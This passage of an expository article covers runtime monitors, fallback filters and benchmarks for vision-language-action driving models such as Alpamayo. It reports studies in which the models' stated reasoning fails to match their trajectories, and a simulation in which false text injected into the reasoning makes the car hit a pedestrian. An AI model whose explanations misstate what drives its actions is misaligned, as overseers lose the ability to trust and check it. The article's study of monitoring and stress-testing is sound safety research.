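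A checker can also make the same mistakes as the model. If both depend on the same camera, mud on the lens affects both. Checking with radar or lidar reduces this problem because these sensors fail in different conditions than cameras do. But this does not help with signs or gestures, which the car can read only through its cameras.

Stopping may itself be dangerous, for instance just beyond the crest of a hill or on a level crossing. A better fallback would choose where to stop, but that requires a map, working sensors and some understanding of the scene, any of which may have failed. The fallback also depends on the level of automation. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system returns control to the driver after a failure, while a Level 3 or 4 system has to keep operating until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition". Returning control is a weak fallback if the driver has stopped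 paying attention, and it is not possible in a robotaxi, which has no driver.

### Filters in commercial systems

NVIDIA gives the most explicit account of a filter around a vision-language-action model. Its DRIVE AV page describes two sets of driving software in the same car, one with safety-certified perception and planning and the other an end-to-end system that includes Alpamayo. TechInformed reported that Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches back to the simpler system when confidence is low. A 2025 product brief has a diagram of the same idea, in which guardrails and checks for anomalies and uncertainty lead to either a validated plan from the AI model or a fallback plan from the modular software.

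This is a Simplex design, although it isn't called one, and its safety depends on the rule for switching. Huang's description emphasises confidence, but a model can be confident and wrong. The guardrails in the diagram could catch such a mistake if they test the path itself. NVIDIA describes them as deterministic, rule-based functions and lists automatic emergency braking among its active safety features. However, these accounts don't give the conditions for switching or the share of driving time spent on the fallback, so an outsider cannot judge whether the car switches early enough or how often it needs to.

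It is also unclear whether the filter now protects a large teacher model or a distilled student, because NVIDIA's page places Alpamayo in the end-to-end system without specifying which one it is. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the robotaxi, van and truck projects on NVIDIA's platform in Europe was in full commercial service in October 2026.

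Waymo's driverless cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it differs from the small, fully verified program in the Simplex design. A learned checker may recognise more kinds of danger than a list of formulas, but its developers face the problem of verifying another neural network.

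Waymo also calls the validation layer independent. But in its December 2025 description, a single component, the world decoder, produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, one decoder error could both produce a bad path and keep the layer from detecting it. Separate sensor processing inside the layer would reduce that risk, but Waymo has not published enough detail to show how separate the layer is from the decoder.

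## Monitoring the model while it drives

When the model misreads the scene, a check on motion can still approve the wrong path. A runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the system during driving and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, can look for signs of the misreading. It needs a signal that tends to change when the model is making a mistake, but it doesn't have to know the right path. Ferrando argues that runtime monitoring suits language models because a monitor can supervise their outputs even though nobody can verify their internal reasoning.

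| What the monitor reads | What raises an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | An image unlike those in the training data | A wrong plan in a familiar-looking scene |
| The model's internal activations | A pattern that departs from successful runs | Failures that barely change the activations |
| Scene meaning (objects, their relations, commands) | A broken rule, such as a straight path before a commanded left turn | Objects that perception missed; situations without a rule |
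| The stated reasoning and the trajectory | A path that does not carry out the stated manoeuvre | A wrong explanation that the path follows |

### Unusual images and internal activations

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input differs from the model's training data. A common tool is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving rebuilds ordinary scenes well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests the scene is unfamiliar.

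Yu and colleagues adapted one such detector, SelfOracle, to the images that Alpamayo 1.5 receives in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. They trained it on about 126,000 images from 630 scenes and tested two versions on 100 of the model's plans, nine of which human annotators had judged unsafe. The simpler version flagged three of the nine unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged none of the unsafe plans and three of the safe ones. On 15 further unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the simpler version caught one and the other caught two.

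The main reason is that a model can plan well from a strange image and badly from an ordinary one. A lorry carrying a boat looks odd, but the car only has to follow it at a normal distance, while a model can steer into the kerb on an ordinary street. Even some of the correct alarms may have little to do with the scene. AlpaSim rebuilds its scenes from recorded drives, and when the car strays from the recorded route, the picture develops visual flaws that also raise the detector's error. Yu and colleagues describe their version as a simple reference point, so a stronger detector might do better.

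Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small model that estimates one quantity from them. The following results come only from robot arms. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of π0.5, a VLA for robots, during successful runs. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how much of the task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Their monitor raises an alarm when the estimated progress falls too far behind that of the average successful run.

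In 600 simulated runs, the probe gave a failed run a higher alarm score than a successful one about 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each reading took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a monitor built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. The probe still scored 90% on tasks missing from its training data, while two monitors that used only the images fell from about 88% to about 66%. If this carried over to cars, it would matter a great deal, because a driving monitor is needed most in unfamiliar scenes.

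But the alarms came late. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe had caught 19% of the failures halfway through a run and 64% by the end. That may be soon enough to stop a robot arm from wasting time, but a car needs the warning before a collision. On a real robot arm, the probe did worse than chance at detecting spilled coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the beans took up too little of the image to change the activations much.

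Progress is also a poor thing to monitor in traffic, because a car in a queue falls behind schedule even when it is driven correctly. A probe for driving would need a different target, such as whether the model has detected a pedestrian at the kerb.

### Rules about what the scene means

A semantic monitor applies rules to objects and their relations. Yu and colleagues describe monitors that use a scene graph, a record with entries such as "pedestrian on crossing" and "ego vehicle approaching crossing". A rule over such entries can catch a car that keeps its distance from everything but fails to yield. It can't catch a failure to yield to a pedestrian who is missing from the graph, so the monitor's reliability depends heavily on whether it has its own perception or uses the driving model's. It also needs data that may not be available. Yu and colleagues could not properly test one because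 the AlpaSim simulator does not provide the state of traffic lights.

The direction-conflict monitor in *Causal Scene Narration*, by Li and colleagues, is a small semantic monitor that compares the last point of the planned path with the navigation command. If the command is to turn left, that point must lie at least 20 degrees to the left while the car approaches the junction. Li and colleagues switch the rule off inside the junction because the rest of a correct path lies almost straight ahead once the car is halfway through its turn, which would cause false alarms. Another rule raises an alarm if the driving model applies the throttle and the car still isn't moving about 1.5 seconds later.

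Neither rule triggered in 96 simulated runs, so the runs don't show how reliably the monitor would catch a wrong turn. There were many failures, and the car covered only about half of the route distance on average, but either the failures were of other kinds or the rules missed them.

The monitor still did harm through the permanent limits on steering and throttle described earlier. When the model had the better scene descriptions, these limits lowered the driving score and cut the distance completed from 51.9% to 48.6%. Without those descriptions, the monitor raised the driving score by 0.68 points, well within the variation between runs. A test of a monitor should therefore include the drives in which it never raises an alarm.

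### Turning past errors into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error margin to the output of a model of any size. Suppose a network estimates from an image how much more room the car has in front than a rule requires. Engineers test it on one moment from each of nine recorded drives not used in its training, and note how much it overestimated the room. The errors, in metres, are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1.

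Suppose a tenth drive comes from the same source. Before anyone measures the errors, each of the ten drives is equally likely to have the largest one, so the chance that the new error exceeds 2.1 metres is at most one in ten. If the monitor subtracts 2.1 metres from every estimate, the result is a lower bound that holds with at least 90% probability. An estimate of 5 metres becomes "at least 2.9 metres", and the monitor certifies the rule as satisfied. An estimate of 1.5 metres becomes −0.6 metres, and the monitor reports the result as uncertain.

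In general, with *n* held-out errors and a permitted failure rate *α*, the margin is a quantile of the errors. It is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, but it assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that each of them was equally likely to have come last.

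The guarantee, called coverage, is an average over cases like those in the calibration data. It does not hold separately for each kind of scene. If 5% of the calibration drives were in fog, the bound could fail in every foggy drive and still hold in 90% of drives overall. The guarantee does not apply in a city or season that the calibration data did not include.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to monitor temporal-logic rules from images. The rules concern the recent past, such as "the space in front has been clear throughout the last 0.4 seconds". The monitor therefore doesn't have to predict the future, but it also doesn't judge the path the car is about to take.

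The network estimates a robustness value for each of several simple rules, which is positive when the car keeps the rule. Software combines these values, taking the lower for "and" and the higher for "or". If every input is a valid lower bound, so is the result. One calibration can therefore cover every rule built from the same simple ones, and engineers can change those rules without retraining the network. In the experiments, Hoxha and colleagues used the stored errors to calculate a tighter margin for each rule.

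They tested the monitor on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. They used 50,000 scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing, each 8.8 seconds long. The images were 64-by-64-pixel drawings of the scene from above, made from the recorded positions of the road users rather than taken by a camera. The test therefore left out the hardest part of perception, finding those road users.

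With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the bounds held at least 90% of the time for every rule, as the theory predicts. The monitor certified a lane-change rule, which requires clear space in front and on both sides, in 77% of time steps, and none of these certificates was false. But the cars satisfied this rule in almost every step, so there were very few steps in which a certificate could have been false.

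The cars broke a different rule in about 4% of steps, and the monitor wrongly certified 31.9% of those steps as safe. This is consistent with the guarantee, because violations were so rare that the monitor could have certified all of them as safe and stayed within its 10% allowance. An alternative version, which estimates each moment separately and then combines the estimates, wrongly certified 10.4% of the steps that broke the rule, but it certified fewer steps overall.

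Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee, in which the bound must hold throughout a scene, not just at one random moment. They calibrated it on the largest error in each scene. This version made no false certifications in the test, but it certified far fewer steps. For the rule that the cars broke in 4% of steps, the share of steps with a certificate fell from 85% to 52%. For another rule, which the cars satisfied in 62% of steps, it fell from 33% to 4%.

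Lowering the permitted failure rate also requires more calibration data. For a rate of one in 100,000, the formula requires at least 99,999 calibration cases, all from the conditions in which the car will drive.

### Comparing the explanation with the path

When a VLA explains its driving, the monitor can also check whether the explanation matches the trajectory. If the explanation is "change lanes to the left" and the trajectory stays in the lane, at least one of the two is wrong. Yu and colleagues tested this check on 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of scenes and manoeuvres.

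Annotators first judged whether each explanation was reliable enough to check anything against, without looking at the trajectory. A reliable explanation had to describe the scene correctly, propose a safe manoeuvre and give reasons that supported it. Of the 150 explanations, 50 (33.3%) failed, and 43 of those contained a claim about the scene that the images did not support. In one case, the model gave a vehicle directly ahead as its reason for keeping its distance, but the vehicle was in the next lane. Seven explanations proposed something unsafe, such as moving left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

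The explanations were mostly reliable for routine driving, with 61 of 75 passing for lane keeping and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. Only 16 of 42 passed for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding, the two manoeuvres where a monitor would be most valuable. One person labelled most of the pairs. A second person independently labelled ten and agreed on the reliability of nine.

The trajectory did not match the explanation in 26 of the 100 reliable cases. Some of these trajectories contradicted the stated manoeuvre, while others left it out or departed from it substantially, for example by slowing down when the explanation described a complete stop. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%).

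Detecting a mismatch automatically is difficult because the explanation refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. In one scene the explanation was that the car would nudge left around a bin. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved to the right, so the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the coordinates alone appear to contradict the explanation.

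Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The simplest looks up phrases in a dictionary and compares them with labels derived from speed and curvature. The second gives the explanation and the coordinates to another AI model, the judge, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. The third, the "lane-aware" monitor, also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map.

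They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of mismatches the monitor finds). The dictionary scored 0.38. The four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 with only the coordinates, and between 0.65 and 0.82 with the lane data. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, scored highest. It found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms, for a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.81.

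The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple proximity alarm, based on the two-second following rule, flagged four unsafe trajectories and 33 safe ones. With only nine unsafe cases, the best monitor's result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The best monitor also flagged seven of 15 further unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. Five of those 15 plans did what their explanation described, so even a perfect comparison of plan and explanation would have approved them.

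Some of the judges' errors came from reading too literally. One rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving forward at a few centimetres per second. The judges also had no data about other vehicles, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance from them.

The test also relied on people to remove unreliable explanations first. Of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set of 150, eight had unreliable explanations, so they were excluded from the monitor's score. A system in a moving car would need to screen explanations automatically before using them.

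### Keeping up with ten plans a second

Alpamayo 1.5 made a new plan every 0.1 seconds in these tests, so a monitor that checks every plan must check ten per second. The table shows the lane-aware monitor's results with each judge.

| Judge | F1 | Typical time per check | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | Not measured | 7 of 9 | 18 of 91 |
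| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 3.75 s | 7 of 9 | 21 of 91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 30.5 s | 7 of 9 | 32 of 91 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 s | 7 of 9 | 38 of 91 |

DeepSeek and Qwen spent most of their time generating hidden reasoning before they answered. In 3.75 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres and uses up more than half of its 6.4-second trajectory. The model Jev is almost fast enough because it returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. However, it flagged more than twice as many safe plans as Opus. Jev took longer than 0.156 seconds on one check in 20, and the timings don't include preparing the lane data.

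A monitor may not need to check every plan, because each one overlaps heavily with the next. Yu and colleagues leave open how often it would need to check. The longest safe gap between checks depends on how soon a bad plan becomes dangerous, which may be several seconds for a drift out of the lane and under one second for a turn towards a pedestrian.

### Why nearly all alarms would be false

Nine of the 100 plans in the test were unsafe because the researchers had looked for varied and difficult situations. On an ordinary drive, the share is presumably far smaller. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is unsafe and that the best monitor keeps the rates it had in the test. Then 100,000 plans produce on average:

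- true alarms: 1 × 7/9 ≈ 0.78
- false alarms: 99,999 × 18/91 ≈ 19,800

In the test, the monitor raised a false alarm on one safe plan in five. At that rate, if the car made ten plans a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about twice a second. If one plan in 100,000 were unsafe, or one in just under three hours of driving, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for each true one. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, there would still be about 250. The false-alarm rate might be lower on quiet roads than in the test, but with one unsafe plan in 100,000, it would have to fall to about one safe plan in 129,000 before half of the alarms were true.

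A more accurate monitor would still raise many false alarms about safety, because mismatches between a plan and its explanation are much more common than dangerous plans. Of the 18 safe plans that the best monitor flagged, 14 really did have a mismatch, but a harmless one. The human annotators found mismatches in 19 of the 91 safe plans, so a monitor that agreed with them perfectly would raise slightly more false alarms than the best monitor did, around 27,000 for each true one.

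One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when a mismatch persists. Because the model replaces its plan every 0.1 seconds, a mismatch that disappears in the next plan hardly affects the car. Yu and colleagues tested a rule requiring two mismatches in a row on 92 of the pairs, with Qwen as the judge. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88, and recall fell from 0.88 to 0.60. These figures imply that false alarms dropped from 16 to two and correct detections from 22 to 15. Requiring three mismatches in a row lost four more correct detections and removed no more false alarms.

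If the same proportions applied to unsafe plans, the number of false alarms for each true one would fall from 25,000 to about 4,700. That is probably optimistic, because the experiment measured mismatches rather than danger. Waiting for a second plan filters out errors that appear in only one plan, but a harmless departure from the explanation may well appear in both.

The other option is to make each alarm less disruptive. A car cannot brake hard twice a second, but software can save the scene for engineers to review, request a new plan from the model or run a slower check. Yu and colleagues suggest matching the alarm threshold to the response. If only the judge's lowest score counts as a mismatch, Opus raises eight alarms on the 100 pairs and seven are correct, but it misses 19 of the 26 mismatches. That setting might suit an alarm that triggers a fallback manoeuvre. If every score below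 the maximum counts, Opus finds all 26 mismatches but flags 77 of the 100 pairs, which is tolerable only for keeping records.

At two alarms a second, even a car that slowed only a little at each alarm would drive slowly all the time. Yu and colleagues ran the monitors on recorded plans, without letting the alarms affect the driving, so their results do not show whether acting on an alarm would make a drive safer.

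### Does the stated reasoning drive the action?

The value of checking an explanation also depends on how the model produced it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. An explanation can be one without being the other. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training examples that link each explanation to a specific driving decision and include only the causes of that decision. Such examples teach a model what a good explanation looks like, but they don't ensure that the model uses its explanation to choose an action.

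The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber with three models in the CARLA simulator. While a model drove on an empty road, they replaced its reasoning with text of their own and kept every other input the same. As a control, they inserted the model's own text in the same way, and the path did not change at all.

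Alpamayo 1.5's planned driving changed with the meaning of the new text. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres on average, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effect built up during the drive, and after 5.9 seconds with the false text about a car ahead, the self-driving car had travelled 20 metres less than normal. The older Alpamayo R1 reacted in the same way, but three to five times more weakly.

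By contrast, ORION, an open driving model with a different design, changed its path in response to text regardless of what the text meant. Nguyen and colleagues took a piece of ORION's own reasoning that slowed the car by 0.44 metres and shuffled the words at random. The shuffled text slowed the car by 0.43 metres, and text that repeated the single word "depicts" slowed it by 0.85 metres.

Simple agreement scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. ORION's reasoning matched its speed changes in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 scored as low as 13% when approaching a stopped car. Nguyen and colleagues explain that ORION's text and path agree because both respond to the same image. Alpamayo scored low partly because it often slowed down early and kept writing that it should slow down after it was already crawling. The same timing mismatch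 could cause false alarms in a monitor that compares text and path.

The size of Alpamayo's response is less certain than its direction. NVIDIA trained the model on real camera images, so CARLA's artificial images may weaken its vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as upper limits.

Foutter and colleagues found a looser connection. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, with a human judging the explanations. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. The two studies are compatible because Alpamayo's path generator receives information from both the images and the text. The text can therefore influence the path even if much of the improvement comes through the images. Foutter and colleagues also didn't change the text to see how the path responded, so their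 comparison doesn't measure the text's influence directly.

They also added hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 generated text that mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and changed its path appropriately in 15.4%. It did both, with the text explaining the path change, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. In one scene, the text included a plan to yield to a cyclist, but the model steered without slowing. A planner that Foutter and colleagues had trained to keep its reasoning consistent did both in 7.6%, or about five scenes. The difference is too small to show that the training helps with rare hazards. The images were artificial and another AI model judged the answers, so the low percentages do not measure how Alpamayo would respond to real hazards.

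Other studies of Alpamayo R1 focus more on whether its explanations match its actions than on whether they cause them. According to Yu and colleagues, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) used keywords and simple rules about motion to compare the model's explanations with the scene and with its actions, and measured how sensitive the model was to disturbances. Such comparisons can expose a false explanation, but ORION shows that a good match does not prove that the explanation influenced the action. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's finding that changed explanations accompany larger path errors does not prove influence either, because a disturbed image can alter both.

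Foutter and colleagues state a general theorem that if a model's path depends on the scene only through its stated reasoning, the scene, the reasoning and the path must all be consistent with one another. A mismatch is therefore evidence that the explanation is not the full basis for the path. A match does not show that it is, because a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its path in some other way.

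If the reasoning text strongly influences the driving, false text can cause a crash. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with the statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The model had stopped every time with its own reasoning, but with the false text it hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. It still stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane, apparently because the car was conspicuous enough to override the text. Alpamayo can also produce such errors on its own. Of the 150 explanations that Yu and colleagues examined, 43 included claims about the scene that the images did not support. A monitor that only compares the text with the path would probably have raised no alarm before the crashes, because the car was doing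 what the text described.

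## What driving benchmarks and stress tests measure

Runtime monitors are meant to detect mistakes while a car is in traffic. Developers look for the same mistakes earlier by running the model on recorded or simulated drives and scoring what it does. Some scores measure how well the model answers questions about a scene, others how closely its planned path matches a recorded one, and others how well it drives. A model can do well on one kind of score and badly on another.

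In a question-answering test, the model receives camera images and answers questions such as why the car should slow down. Another AI model usually scores the answers by comparing them with reference answers. On one such test, LingoQA, NVIDIA reports a score of 79.2 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 72.2 for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model of about the same size. On NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did not build for driving, scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. GPT-5.5's higher score does not show that it would drive better, because question-answering tests don't check the planned path. A model can describe a red light correctly and still plan a path through it.

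Open-loop testing compares the model's planned trajectory with a recorded human drive. The next image always comes from the recording, regardless of what the model plans. In closed-loop testing, the model's outputs steer a simulated or real car, so a mistake changes the images the cameras capture next.

A few closed-loop tests use a real car. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) gave general-purpose language models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones, while a human supervisor sat ready to brake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second, taking 5 minutes 22 seconds to drive 135 metres, or about 1.5 km/h. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9%, 10% and 45% in its three attempts. Each model made all its attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from the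 earlier ones. Two or three runs are too few to rank the models, and the course had no traffic.

### A small error that hits a cyclist

The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions:

ADE = (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n

Here pᵢ is the planned position at moment *i*, and qᵢ is where the human-driven car was at that moment.

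Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a cyclist 15 metres ahead rides in the same direction at 5 m/s. In the recording, the driver keeps a straight line and passes the cyclist with one metre to spare. Path A keeps the driver's speed but drifts towards the cyclist. Path B keeps the driver's line but brakes at 2 m/s² until the car matches the cyclist's speed. Their distances from the recording, in metres, are:

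| Seconds ahead | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (drifts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Path B (brakes) | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 13.75 | 5.9 |

On path A, the car reaches the cyclist's back wheel after three seconds. By then it is 1.2 metres to the side of the driver's line, where there was only one metre of room, so it hits the cyclist. On path B, the car never gets closer than 8.75 metres to the cyclist, but the path's error is ten times as large as path A's.

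*Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by the self-driving research group KE:SAI, has a similar example. The recorded car drives at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h has an average displacement error (ADE) of 18.75 metres, while a plan that swerves 1.8 metres off the road has an ADE of 0.90 metres.

A model can achieve a low ADE without seeing the road. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration but matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Cars mostly keep moving as they were, so extrapolating their current motion usually gives a path close to the recorded one.

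NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult samples, but it uses a more generous measure. The model produces six trajectories, and only the one closest to the recording is scored. A car can follow only one trajectory, and the measure does not test whether the model would pick the closest one. The error for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, an earlier model, is half a centimetre larger.

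### What the main benchmarks penalise

NAVSIM keeps the real recordings but replaces displacement error with a set of safety and progress checks. Software moves the car along the planned path for four seconds, without letting the model revise its plan. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the first version's formula is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC drops to 0 (or in some cases ½) if the car causes a collision, and DAC drops to 0 if it leaves the road. The other terms cover time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. Path A above scores 0. If path B gets full marks for everything except progress, where it covers 26 of the driver's 40 metres, it scores 0.86.

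The second version adds checks for driving direction and traffic lights, and ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced this filter so that a car can briefly enter the opposite lane to get round an obstacle without penalty. The filter also ignores any mistake that the human and the model share.

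Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of situation. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. One of its two scoring protocols also multiplies by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route gets 50 points, while one that finishes without hitting anyone but drives too slowly twice gets 49. A system called Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under this protocol and 73.86 under the other.

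Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 systems in May 2026. These five show the range, with Bench2Drive scores under the more lenient protocol:

| System | NAVSIM, first version | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SimLingo, a VLA | Not reported | 86.0 | 67% |
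| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |

Even SparseDriveV2, which had the highest driving score of the 15, committed an infraction or failed to finish on 66 of the 220 routes. Bench2Drive's designers fill the routes with difficult situations, so this result doesn't show how often such a system would fail on an ordinary trip.

In September, *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reported the best results so far on both versions of NAVSIM, with a system that learns by trial and error in simulation instead of imitating human paths. Its teacher model averaged 93.57 on nuPlan, an older simulator built from recorded traffic, and outscored a replay of the human drives. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the teacher receives information about the scene that the camera-only system doesn't have, and the human drivers were not trying to maximise their nuPlan score.

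KE:SAI considers NAVSIM nearly saturated, with researchers adding much complexity for small gains. The benchmark also has no computing limits, so a model can score well even if it is too large or slow for a car. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong therefore organised a challenge in AlpaSim, the closed-loop simulator that Yu and colleagues used for their monitors. Each submitted model must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory, and the target speed is ten plans a second. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the challenge measures how long a model can drive without an at-fault incident, such as a collision or leaving the road.

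Outside the challenge, NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in each score, so it does not show that the larger model drives better. NVIDIA's post gives no unit, so readers cannot convert the score into incidents per kilometre.

Waymo's end-to-end dataset consists of rare and difficult recorded scenes, and its main measure is the Rater Feedback Score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, includes this score among the field's benchmarks. A plan scores well if it is close to a path that human raters judged good, even when the original driver did something else. Path B would score higher if a rater had approved of waiting behind the cyclist. The test is still open-loop, because the plan does not affect the next image.

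### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones?

Displacement error is a poor predictor of closed-loop score. Among seven systems that Wang and colleagues compared, UniAD had the smallest error (0.73 metres) and the second-lowest closed-loop score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean a smaller error always goes with a higher score. Recalculating it from the paper's table gives about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is reliably different from zero.

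NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving much better. Across eight systems, their rank correlation with Bench2Drive scores was 0.90. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.98 by a standard approximation. The scores also come from separate publications, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a system's training data or image network may have differed between the two tests.

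Progress was the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for the collision part was only 0.45, largely because all eight systems scored almost the same on it (97.8 to 99.5). SafeDrive had the best collision score but came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because the protocol used for these figures does not count slow driving in the driving score. A benchmark on which progress best predicts success measures how well a system completes routes, and much less how rarely it hurts anyone.

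One cause of the remaining disagreement is that small errors accumulate. If a plan points one degree too far to the right, the car is about a metre off its line after four seconds at 50 km/h. An open-loop test records the error, but the next plan still starts from the car's logged position. In a closed-loop test, the model has to plan from the wrong position, which human drivers rarely occupied in its training data, so its next plan may be worse.

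Cao and colleagues built the second version of NAVSIM to capture some of this effect. Before any test, software renders images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The model plans first from the real image and then from the rendered ones. The second-stage score gives the most weight to the views closest to where the first plan would have taken the car. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages.

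In a test on 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation between planners in nuPlan's closed-loop score (a correlation of 0.89), compared with about 70% for a single stage (0.83). But these planners received the true positions of all road users, so the comparison leaves out perception errors, which are the main concern with a model that drives from camera images.

Open-loop results can be more informative when the systems are similar. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as one family of models grew, but the relationship did not hold between different designs. A company can therefore use an open-loop score, which takes little compute, to compare versions of its own model, but it is weak evidence for choosing between a VLA and a conventional planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous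 Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting at least one score from real recordings and one from a simulator in which traffic reacts.

### A small policy that beats Alpamayo

In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* introduced a driving model with 68 million parameters that scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, each almost 150 times as large. The smaller model has no language model and writes no explanations. Its inputs are the current image from a single front camera, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Training took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

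Much of the work went into preventing shortcuts. A model that receives its current speed as an input can keep its training error low by predicting that the speed will stay the same, and then it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A model that receives route points can steer towards them even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore trained the network in three stages. The network first learned to interpret images, then to drive with its speed as an input, and finally to use route points, which were missing from 75% of the examples in the last stage.

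The result shows that a model can do well in AlpaSim without reasoning in words. A high AlpaSim score is therefore not evidence that a VLA understands unusual scenes or that its explanations help it drive.

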